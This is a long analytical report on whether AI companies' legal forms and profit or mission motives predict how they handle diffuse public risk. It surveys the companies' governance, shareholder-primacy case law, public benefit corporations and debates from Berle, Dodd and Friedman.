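# Profit, mission and risk: does the motive of an AI company predict how it treats danger to the public?

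## The question and the companies it concerns

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they differ in whom they answer to. Google and Meta are ordinary businesses owned by their shareholders. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also take investors' money, but each has legally committed itself to a public mission and given a separate body power over its board of directors. Many people expect a company run for profit to give too little weight to harm that falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers, and expect a company with a mission to give it more. Others doubt that the mission changes much, and a few think it makes things worse.

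In this report, the profit motive is a company's aim of raising its owners' financial return. The mission motive is the aim of serving a stated public purpose, even if doing so lowers that return. Diffuse risk is possible harm spread over many people who have no contract with the company and little power over it. An AI model that helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers would pose diffuse risk, because the patients never bought anything from the model's maker. A wrong answer to a paying user is mostly not a diffuse risk, because that user can complain, cancel or sue.

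### Law, morals and forecasts

Debate on this subject conflates three questions. The legal question is what directors owe to shareholders and to the public. The moral question is what a company owes to the people it may harm, whatever the law permits. The forecasting question is whether knowing a company's motive helps predict its conduct.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. In 2024 Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the company's legal form gives its board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue directors who did the opposite. We can't predict from this which the directors will choose. A company with a plain duty to its shareholders may also take great care, because accidents are expensive. And a company that neglects the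 safety of strangers is not excused because everyone expected it to.

Almost any fact about a company carries some information about its conduct, so the question needs a stricter test. Motive predicts conduct if knowing whether a company pursues profit or a mission improves forecasts that already account for its size, its rivals and the laws it works under. Motive, or the legal form that expresses it, could pass this test without causing the conduct. For example, cautious founders may choose an unusual legal form and also hold back risky products. The form would then indicate caution without causing it, and a government that imposed it on every AI company would probably gain little.

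### Two rival predictions

The case that profit-driven companies neglect diffuse risk is that a month's delay for safety costs the owners a month's revenue, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Israel saw a "very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model, while extra testing time gives more confidence that a launch is safe. When a decision harms others and the decision-maker does not bear that harm, economists call it an externality. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave externalities as the reason for the company's unusual structure. He told TIME that markets handle many things very well, but counted among the exceptions AI models that develop autonomy, threats to national security and economic upheaval.

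Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who as OpenAI directors had voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, put the point more strongly. In an article that TIME quotes, they wrote that self-regulation "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They meant this to include companies with the best of intentions, so their argument supports the worry about profit but also weakens the hope that a mission is the remedy.

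The rival prediction starts from the commercial pressures that a company with a mission shares with its competitors. It needs the same computing power, pays its staff partly in shares, and loses customers if its models fall behind. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier, and asked what its board would concede when the money ran short. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same pressure in the company's own account. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own AI research.

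People on this side usually cite Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's directors at the time had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Yet nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), and Altman was back within days. The episode is good evidence that a board with a mission can lose a dispute with staff and investors. It is weaker evidence about safety, because an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

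A mission might also add to the danger. TIME reports that Anthropic's leaders believe the company must train world-leading models to do good safety research on them. Anyone who believes this has a reason beyond profit to build a hazardous system, while someone who only wants profit could earn the same return in another business. Fan and Nguyen also raise the possibility that startups that write public goals into their structure may neglect ordinary good governance.

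A third possibility is that a mission restrains a company while money is plentiful but stops restraining it when money is short. The answer would then depend on the period studied.

### The legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and supervise the managers. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. How far this duty requires them to pursue profit depends on statutes and court rulings. Fan and Nguyen explain that in a typical young company funded by venture capital, the investors take board seats and preferred shares with special rights, and together they often hold most of the votes. They can then influence the budget, the choice of senior managers and any sale of the company.

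A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. A PBC's directors are chosen in the same way as those of other for-profit companies, unless the company arranges otherwise.

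A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, a rule that economists and lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. The rule does allow a nonprofit to control a for-profit company, which is how OpenAI works.

A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for particular people, who can take the trustees to court for misusing it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that carries no claim on profits but gives the trust the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. That makes it a mission guardian, a person or body that can override investors for the sake of the mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is also a mission guardian.

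### The main developers in December 2026

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Mission guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | The trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of that vote in the founders' hands | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control, unlisted | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | OpenAI Foundation |
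| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a listed for-profit company | Shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet | None known |
| Meta | Listed for-profit company | Shareholders | None known |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Shareholders, with Elon Musk in control of the vote | None known |
| DeepSeek | Unlisted Chinese for-profit company | Founder Liang Wenfeng has control, with a stake of about 67% | None known |
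| Mistral | Unlisted French simplified joint-stock company | As its own articles provide | None known |

Anthropic's row is the newest. The company closed its first public share offering on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together, so the trust's power is limited even under the formal rules.

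OpenAI may follow Anthropic to the stock market. In July, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the heads of Nubank and BNY were joining OpenAI's boards ahead of a possible listing in 2027. According to Stokel-Walker, the Foundation's power over the directors rests on a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general.

Google DeepMind and Meta have a simple legal form. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, listed both as public for-profit businesses. Both have long had a class of founders' shares with extra votes, so "shareholders" in the table does not necessarily mean ordinary investors.

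The same list included xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation with the registered purpose of advancing scientific discovery. Investors in xAI now hold shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which went public in June 2026. SpaceX told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that shares of one class carry ten votes each and elect most of the directors, and that Musk would control the vote for those directors and for the rest of the board. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Musk's share of the votes at 84%.

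DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is about as secure. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), which draws on Chinese company records, estimates his direct and indirect stake at 67.42%. The latest funding round raised at least 100 billion yuan from 31 new investors, who bought into a holding partnership. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the partnership, so the investors have a claim on the profits but very little say in decisions.

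Mistral's *Legal notice* gives the company's legal form. French law lets a company of this type set most of its governance rules in its own articles of association, so the form alone reveals little about who is in charge. ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee when it invested in 2025, but described the role as advisory.

The companies in the table differ in who controls them as well as in whether they pursue profit or a mission. At SpaceX and DeepSeek one person can outvote everybody else, and at Anthropic the founders can do so on general shareholder matters. Such a company answers to its investors only as far as its founders choose. Calling xAI or DeepSeek "profit-driven" because of its legal form is therefore a guess about what Musk or Liang wants.

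### What counts as care

Either prediction needs conduct that outsiders can observe. The useful signs are those that cost the company something and mainly protect other people.

- Delaying a release. This counts if the model was ready to sell and the company held it back for testing or safeguards. A delay because the product did not work is ordinary business.
- Refusing revenue, by turning away a customer or a use that would endanger third parties. Outsiders seldom hear of sales that never happened, so this sign is probably under-reported.
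- Spending on safety, in money, staff and computing power. Much of this work also makes a product more reliable, and a pure profit-seeker would buy that part anyway.
- Disclosing bad results, such as a failed test or an accident, before a journalist or a regulator forces the matter.
- Keeping a promise once it is costly. AI companies publish safety frameworks, their rules on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Some have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches set danger limits without adequate safeguards. Such a promise is cheap while the limit is far off. It becomes informative when the limit arrives and a rival is ahead.

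The list excludes formal powers because their existence doesn't show how a company uses them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports, although under the company's safety framework the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. An unused veto could mean that managers are careful enough never to need it, or that the committee is timid. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence, because the worst harms are rare and a careless company can be lucky for years.

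### Why the forecast is hard

AI companies and their investors can have mixed motives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told investors repeatedly in May 2026 that the goal was artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The investors who have since bought in want other things as well. They include the internet company Tencent and, as reported in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, whose interests may be neither profit nor a mission in the sense used here. Mistral also has a stated purpose beyond selling its product, which is to let businesses and governments keep control of their own AI, as announced in its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Its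 investors include the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

The OpenAI Foundation can have mixed motives, because it may have to halt a profitable model but grows richer when the company does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put its interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

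Outsiders also have only a company's statements and legal form to judge its motives by. Companies adapt their statements to their audience. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, writing for investors, played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety; a company courting regulators or idealistic recruits has reason to exaggerate it. Legal form is harder to fake, but it changes. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and now runs its business through a PBC. A forecast based on its legal form in 2018 would have been about a different kind of organisation from today's.

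The sample is also small, with seven companies in the table, two of which have guardians. If motive had no bearing on safety and the companies were ranked at random, those two would take the top two places once in 21 times. If they came first and third instead, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about once in ten times. The two are also not independent. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, so as a test of whether missions work, the two companies are closer to one observation than to two. Larger samples exist only in other industries, such as health care and energy, where owners differ in similar ways but the dangers are not the same.

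## What the law requires directors to do for shareholders

Some people who expect profit-driven AI companies to neglect public safety think the law leaves those companies no choice. They argue that directors owe their duties to shareholders, that those duties mean maximising shareholders' returns, and that courts enforce them. If all three premises held, the board of an ordinary corporation would break the law by giving up profit to protect the public, and a company's legal form would therefore be a strong guide to its conduct.

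Shareholder primacy is the view that directors must, or should, run a company for its shareholders' benefit. Whether the law requires this depends on statutes and court judgments. In the United States the most important of these come from Delaware, whose corporate law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Whom the directors serve

The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. The company had paid special dividends of at least $10 million a year from 1913 to 1915. In 1916, according to Quimbee's summary of the case, Henry Ford announced that it would stop paying them and put future profits into the business, including into cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who held a tenth of the shares and had started a rival car company, sued. Ford testified that he had made enough money and wanted to spread the benefits more widely.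 The court ordered a special dividend of about $19 million and wrote that a corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of stockholders". Lawyers still cite this sentence, as Kawaguchi notes in an article on the case, and still argue about how broadly it applies.

The ruling in Dodge v. Ford probably requires less of directors than its fame suggests. The judges refused to stop Ford from building a huge new factory, saying they were not business experts. Ford also had commercial reasons to keep its cash. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a very profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of money for the factory. Ford instead chose the weakest defence available, which was that the policy was a kindness to the public.

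The Delaware Court of Chancery reached a similar result in *eBay v. Newmark* in 2010. Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, let most people post for free, and its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, intended to keep it that way. eBay had bought 28.4% of the shares in 2004. To prevent eBay from taking over, the two men adopted a rights plan, which dilutes the holding of anyone who buys more than a set number of shares. They argued that the plan would protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The court said that pursuing other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". It held that directors may not use such a plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision*, 2010).

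According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court cancelled the rights plan and a share issue, but it upheld a change to the board that kept eBay from electing a director on its own. It did not order craigslist to start charging for advertisements. Newmark and Buckmaster, who held most of the votes, could go on running a largely free website as long as they did not use the company's legal powers against a minority shareholder to make that policy permanent.

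The duty to shareholders is strictest when a company is for sale. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a judgment that reviews a century of Delaware law, describes the leading case, *Revlon* (1986). The directors of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had favoured one bidder partly because he promised to support the price of notes that the company had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the board had to get stockholders the best price once it had decided to sell for cash. Before that point, directors may look after creditors, staff or neighbours if shareholders gain from it in the long run. Shareholders who have been bought out for cash no longer own a stake through which they could gain. So if an ordinary AI company decided to sell itself for cash, its directors could not accept a lower bid because the bidder seemed more careful with dangerous models.

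These cases support the premise that directors owe their duties to shareholders and, with one amendment, the premise about returns. According to Laster, directors must maximise the company's value over the long term, and may consider everybody else's interests as a means of doing so. Laster adds that a company which becomes a pariah by doing profound harm to the wider economy will not create durable value for its shareholders, so directors "can and should" think about such harm. This gives the public some protection, but only while harming the public would also reduce the company's long-term value.

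### What courts leave to the directors

The premise about enforcement is the weak one. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when somebody sues them. For most decisions that test is the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest.

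*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a 1968 Illinois case, shows how much discretion directors have. The Chicago Cubs were losing money and were the only major-league baseball team that played no night games at home. William Shlensky, a minority shareholder, sued to make the directors install floodlights. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the shares, refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case without a trial. It suggested its own business reason for the refusal, that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark, and did not require the directors to prove that this had been their reason.

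The craigslist directors faced a stricter test because courts distrust takeover defences, which can also protect directors' own jobs. In the same judgment, the court said that for ordinary decisions it would defer to any rational view of how charitable gifts or higher wages might help shareholders. Courts would normally defer in the same way to a decision to delay an AI model or to release it early, so a shareholder would find it as hard to challenge a release they thought reckless as a delay they thought a waste of money.

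Directors' discretion does not extend to breaking the law. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company that had lost 29 miners in an explosion the year before, the Delaware court held that a director cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it seek profit through illegal acts. Some economists and lawyers had argued that a company may break the law whenever the violation earns more than the fine. Laster writes that this view "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". The rule makes regulation more effective, because directors cannot lawfully weigh a ban against the profit from ignoring it, but it adds no protection against new kinds of AI danger that no statute yet covers.

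### The duty to watch for danger

Directors can also breach their duty by failing to pay attention. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had made illegal payments to doctors, the Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious wrongdoing to them. Later cases added that they must not consciously ignore its reports. For two decades shareholders almost always lost such suits, because even a bad system could satisfy the duty.

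That changed somewhat with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products, close its factories and raise money on poor terms. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case go ahead because the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Managers had dealt with government inspectors, but the court held that the board itself had to make an effort to oversee a risk so central to the business.

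In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed, killing 346 people. No board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash the directors had treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The families of the dead had to sue separately. The judge acknowledged that it might seem callous to treat the company and its shareholders as victims too, but this kind of suit could remedy only their losses.

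In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. Meta's shareholders brought one over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had obtained data on Facebook users. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) reports that they accused the company's leaders of ignoring warnings and then using investors' money to pay a $5 billion fine. The shareholders claimed $7 billion. The case was the first of the *Caremark* type to reach trial, and it settled a day after the trial began. The court has since approved a payment of $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). That is less than 3% of the claim.

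Oversight duties therefore protect the public when harm to them also hurts the company, through a fine, a recall or a collapse in sales. These duties are much stronger where a law already exists. Ice cream and airliners are heavily regulated, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend *Caremark* from illegality to ordinary business risk. An AI company's directors would be in serious legal difficulty if they had no system for learning about breaches of a safety statute. It is much less clear that they would be liable for overlooking a danger that no statute covers. Fan and Nguyen propose to close part of this gap by amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Blue Bell and Boeing both lacked a board committee for their main danger, which gives the proposal some support, although a committee can meet regularly without improving safety.

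### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta shareholder James McRitchie tried to turn directors' duty to shareholders into a duty to the public. He argued that most investors spread their money over the whole market, and that institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Their returns, he said, depend much more on the economy than on Meta, so if Meta earns more by harming other companies' workers and customers, these investors lose on the rest of their portfolios. He concluded that directors who serve "stockholders" must avoid profits that cost the economy more than Meta gains.

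The complaint relied on reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to worse body image among teenage girls, and that its managers had kept changes to Facebook that made users angrier, because the changes also increased engagement. When Meta's board opposed shareholder proposals on such harms, it pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie replied that the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

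Laster dismissed the case. At that stage the court had to assume the alleged facts were true, so the ruling did not depend on doubting the harm. Laster held that directors of a Delaware corporation owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. *Revlon* was strong evidence for this, because many of the noteholders Revlon's board had tried to protect were probably also stockholders, and the Supreme Court still refused to let the board consider their interests as noteholders.

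McRitchie's theory also has a weakness that does not depend on precedent, because what is good for a portfolio is not always good for the public. Laster takes this point from two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock. An investor who owns every company in an industry gains if they all produce less and charge more, but the public loses. In AI, such an investor might welcome a slower race between laboratories, but might also welcome a cartel.

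Laster conceded that McRitchie had raised "a serious concern" about externalities but thought corporate law was the wrong tool for addressing it. Companies can choose where to incorporate, so a state that made its corporate law strict would lose them. Insurance Journal's *Meta Investors Settlement With Zuckerberg Takes Heat Off Delaware* (2025) gives some support for this. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it was moving its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada and urged others to follow. Earlier that year, soon after Meta's representatives met the governor, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a controlling shareholder.

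Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, long held that the public should rely on regulation to restrain companies and should expect them to seek profit by every legal means. Laster notes that Strine has been more sympathetic to reforming corporate law since he retired, partly because companies use their power to weaken regulation. If that is right, Laster's division of labour is flawed, because the companies that create externalities may be able to stop regulators from dealing with them.

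### Public benefit corporations

A company can choose a different duty for its directors. Laster drafted sample clauses for a corporation's charter, its founding legal document, that would forbid the company from profiting at the economy's expense. Few founders have wanted anything so strict. OpenAI and Anthropic use the public benefit corporation (PBC), whose rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

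The statute requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, outside interests and the stated public benefit, but does not weight or rank them. Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. A director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. In practice, this is the business judgment rule applied to a wider aim.

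The statute can also protect directors from having to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a PBC director without a conflict of interest fails to balance the interests the law requires, that failure doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says it does, so the charter can excuse the director from damages. Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict.

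Directors owe no duty to the non-shareholders whose interests they must balance, so only shareholders can sue to enforce that requirement. To sue, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $83 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's share offering, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a small investment fund could bring a case. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it would probably be worth more than $10 billion. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, and the OpenAI Foundation could each sue alone, but most investors would have to combine their holdings. No such suit has ever been reported in Delaware, according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026).

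At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought that Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is also a PBC, told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely".

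A public benefit corporation can also give up that status. The 2017 edition of the Delaware Code required approval from two-thirds of the shares to do so. Delaware removed that requirement in 2020, so the ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. A company that wants a higher threshold has to write one into its own governing documents.

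The PBC form lets directors be candid about their reasons. Ford and the craigslist directors got into trouble because they admitted that they were not trying to enrich shareholders, but directors of a PBC can record public safety in the minutes as their reason for a costly decision. They can probably do so even when selling the company, since the balancing duty has no exception for a sale.

### Nonprofits and attorneys general

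A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe loyalty and care to the organisation and its purpose. OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate, which Latsonas quotes, stated that the corporation was not organised "for the private gain of any person" and dedicated its property irrevocably to its purpose. For such a board, money is only a means to the mission, but the board must still be careful with it because waste harms the mission.

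Donors and intended beneficiaries usually cannot sue over how a charity spends its funds. The state's attorney general, an elected official in both Delaware and California, is responsible for enforcement and can investigate, sue directors and oppose a transfer of charitable property. Attorneys general therefore represent the public in a way that no shareholder does, and the two in California and Delaware used this power to negotiate conditions when OpenAI reorganised. But attorneys general have many charities to watch, limited staff and their own political concerns.

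Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could also sue a PBC that strayed from its public benefit. The statute's wording makes this doubtful, because its shareholding threshold applies to "any other type of action" to enforce the balancing duty, and an attorney general normally owns no shares. If the attorney general cannot sue on this ground, the office's power over OpenAI comes mainly through the nonprofit that controls the company, and Anthropic, which has no charitable parent, is less exposed to action by the attorney general.

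### British company law

Google DeepMind is based in London, and section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 applies to the directors of its British company. They must act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to other matters, including the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, and the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment. Large companies must publish a yearly statement explaining how their directors did this.

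An ordinary Delaware corporation has no such list, so British directors have a clearer duty to at least consider outsiders. But the aim is still to benefit the members, so the section is closer to Delaware's long-term shareholder value than to the balancing required of a PBC's directors. Enforcement is no stronger. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that held 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue the oil company's directors over their climate strategy. The court refused, largely because the directors were entitled to decide how much weight to give each matter. Enforcement matters even less in practice for DeepMind, because its only member belongs to Alphabet.

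### A six-month delay

Suppose a company has a new model ready to sell, and waiting six months for better safeguards would cost it $5 billion in profit. Its safety staff think an immediate release has a 2% chance of leading to a disaster that the delay would prevent. The disaster would cost outsiders $300 billion and the company $100 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and lost value. These invented figures illustrate where the legal forms differ.

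The delay would cost the company $5 billion. It would save the company an expected $2 billion (2% of $100 billion) and outsiders an expected $6 billion. The total expected benefit of $8 billion exceeds the cost, but shareholders would end up $3 billion worse off.

| Board of | May | Must | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary corporation | Delay if it honestly believes that this serves the company's long-term value, or release | Inform itself, oversee the company's central risks and obey any law that bars the release | Delay while conceding that shareholders will lose by it in the long run |
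| A PBC | Delay for the public's sake and say so, or release | Do the same, weigh the outsiders' $6 billion against the shareholders' $3 billion, and report on its public benefit at least every two years | Leave either side out of the balance |
| A nonprofit | Delay, or release if it believes that this serves the mission better | Judge both options by the mission and obey the law | Release in order to enrich insiders |

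On these figures an ordinary board seems bound to release, but that depends on the 2% chance of disaster. If the directors believe the chance is above 5%, the delay is worth its cost even when only the shareholders' losses count. If they believe it is below 1.25%, the delay is not worth its cost even when everybody's losses count. The legal form affects the decision only between those two numbers, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident that precisely. An ordinary board that wants to wait can therefore adopt an estimate above 5% in good faith, and a PBC's board that wants to release can adopt one below 1.25%.

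A nonprofit board might also decide not to wait. It might judge that $5 billion would pay for safety research that prevents more harm than the delay would, or that its mission requires it to stay ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI combines two of the forms. According to Latsonas, the mission has priority in safety and security decisions, and the directors balance it against shareholders' interests in other decisions. OpenAI's directors should therefore reason about a delay like this one more like a nonprofit's board than like an ordinary PBC's.

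If the board released the model and the disaster followed, the injured outsiders could sue the company for negligence. But they could not sue the directors for weighing their interests badly, whichever of the three forms the company took.

### Can ordinary directors take safety seriously?

Weiss argues that directors can prioritize safety, and that OpenAI and Anthropic overstated the legal risk when they explained their unusual structures. Directors may treat unsafe AI as bad for business, which a young company short of cash has good reason to believe. Shareholders who suspect another motive would have to prove bad faith or a decision so irrational that it amounted to waste. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, though such promises do not protect a director who deliberately sacrifices shareholders' wealth. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway,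 because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals.

The argument about reputation is now the weakest. It applies to private startups, but Anthropic has been listed since November and OpenAI may follow. Shareholders of listed companies have no future deals with the founders to protect, and they often sue, as Meta's shareholders have sued its directors. The business judgment rule would still protect Anthropic's directors, so Weiss's conclusion probably still holds, though it has less support.

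Weiss is equally sceptical that a PBC restrains directors who want profit, and thinks an ordinary corporation could use contracts to achieve much of what a PBC does, for instance by giving a safety-minded outsider a veto over certain decisions. If Weiss is right on both points, the choice between an ordinary corporation and a PBC affects the reasons directors may openly give for their decisions more than it affects what they can do.

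Unless a specific law bars the release, all three boards in the example could find a lawful way either to wait or to go ahead. The law does not force an ordinary company to ignore public risk, and a PBC or a nonprofit can give that risk less weight than its founders intended. Statutes and judgments can establish what a board may or must do, but predicting which of the three would wait requires evidence of how boards behave.

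## Whether companies have moral duties to the public

Corporate law usually leaves a board free either to delay a risky product or to release it, so the board must choose on other grounds. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued for nearly a century about whether those grounds may include the safety of people outside the company. Almost all think that companies should obey the law and not cheat anyone. They disagree about harms that no law yet covers, and about who should pay to prevent them.

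### Berle and Dodd

The modern debate began with two American law professors during the Depression. In 1931 Adolf Berle argued that managers hold their powers in trust for shareholders. Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, shared Berle's wish to stop managers from taking profits for themselves, but thought companies exist for more than shareholders' profit.

1. The law permits and encourages business mainly because it serves the community, not because it enriches its owners.
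2. A corporation is an institution distinct from its shareholders, and its managers are trustees of that institution.
3. The public increasingly expects business to accept responsibilities to workers, customers and the community, as a profession does.
4. Managers may therefore use some of the company's money to meet those responsibilities.

Dodd concluded that managers may serve the public as well as shareholders, but not that they must. He quoted Owen Young, an executive at General Electric, who felt responsible to more than 50,000 shareholders, nearly 100,000 workers, and the customers and general public. Dodd looked to managers for public spirit because most shareholders never went near the business. But he also saw that managers had a selfish reason to call themselves everybody's guardians. If they served only investors, other people would take over the job of protecting everyone else,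 and managers would lose some of their power to them.

Berle (1932), replying in the same journal, accepted Dodd's view as social theory. But he compared the great industrial managers to princes and objected that nothing yet made them behave responsibly.

1. The managers of large companies control other people's savings.
2. Their duty to shareholders is the only enforceable limit on that control.
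3. If the law weakens this duty before creating another, the managers' power becomes absolute in practice.
4. The law should therefore keep the duty to shareholders until there is "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else".

The second premise is the doubtful one, because a duty to shareholders stops managers from robbing investors but not from harming strangers at a profit, which investors may welcome.

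By 1954 Berle believed that practice had settled the argument "squarely in favor of Professor Dodd's contention", according to The New York Review of Books. But even public benefit corporations still lack the enforceable scheme Berle had asked for.

### Friedman and the rules of the game

Dodd's opponents today more often cite the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that an executive should not pursue public aims at the owners' expense.

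1. A corporate executive is an agent of the company's owners and should run it as they wish.
2. The owners generally want as much money as possible within the basic rules of society.
3. An executive who gives up profit for a public aim spends other people's money, and so in effect taxes them and decides how to use the proceeds.
4. Taxing and public spending are tasks for government, which voters and courts can hold in check.
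5. Executives should therefore pursue profit within the rules and leave public aims to government.

One of Friedman's examples is an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's own interest requires.

Friedman's argument against managers spending other people's money on social causes leaves room for a company with a mission. He had no objection to a sole owner who gives up profit for a good cause. He also accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose such as running a hospital or a school, and that its manager then serves that purpose. Investors who buy shares in a company that has already announced its mission are in a similar position, so his objection applies only weakly to Anthropic.

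An ordinary company's duties to the public depend largely on what the rules are. Early in the essay, the rules include both law and "ethical custom", but by the end they include only "open and free competition without deception or fraud". A company that endangers the lives of bystanders may be breaking the rules under the first wording, even if no statute forbids it, but probably isn't under the second.

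Friedman considered the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politicians. He answered that people who have failed to persuade the majority to support a public programme should not pursue it through companies instead. This is a good answer when a legislature has debated a rule and rejected it, but a poor one when a company has discovered a danger that legislators have never heard of.

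The argument is weaker when companies help to write the rules. Weakening a safety law may be a company's most profitable move in a given year. If Friedman's proviso forbids this, then companies have a public duty that can cost them profit. If it doesn't, the fourth premise fails, because government no longer sets the limits independently of the companies.

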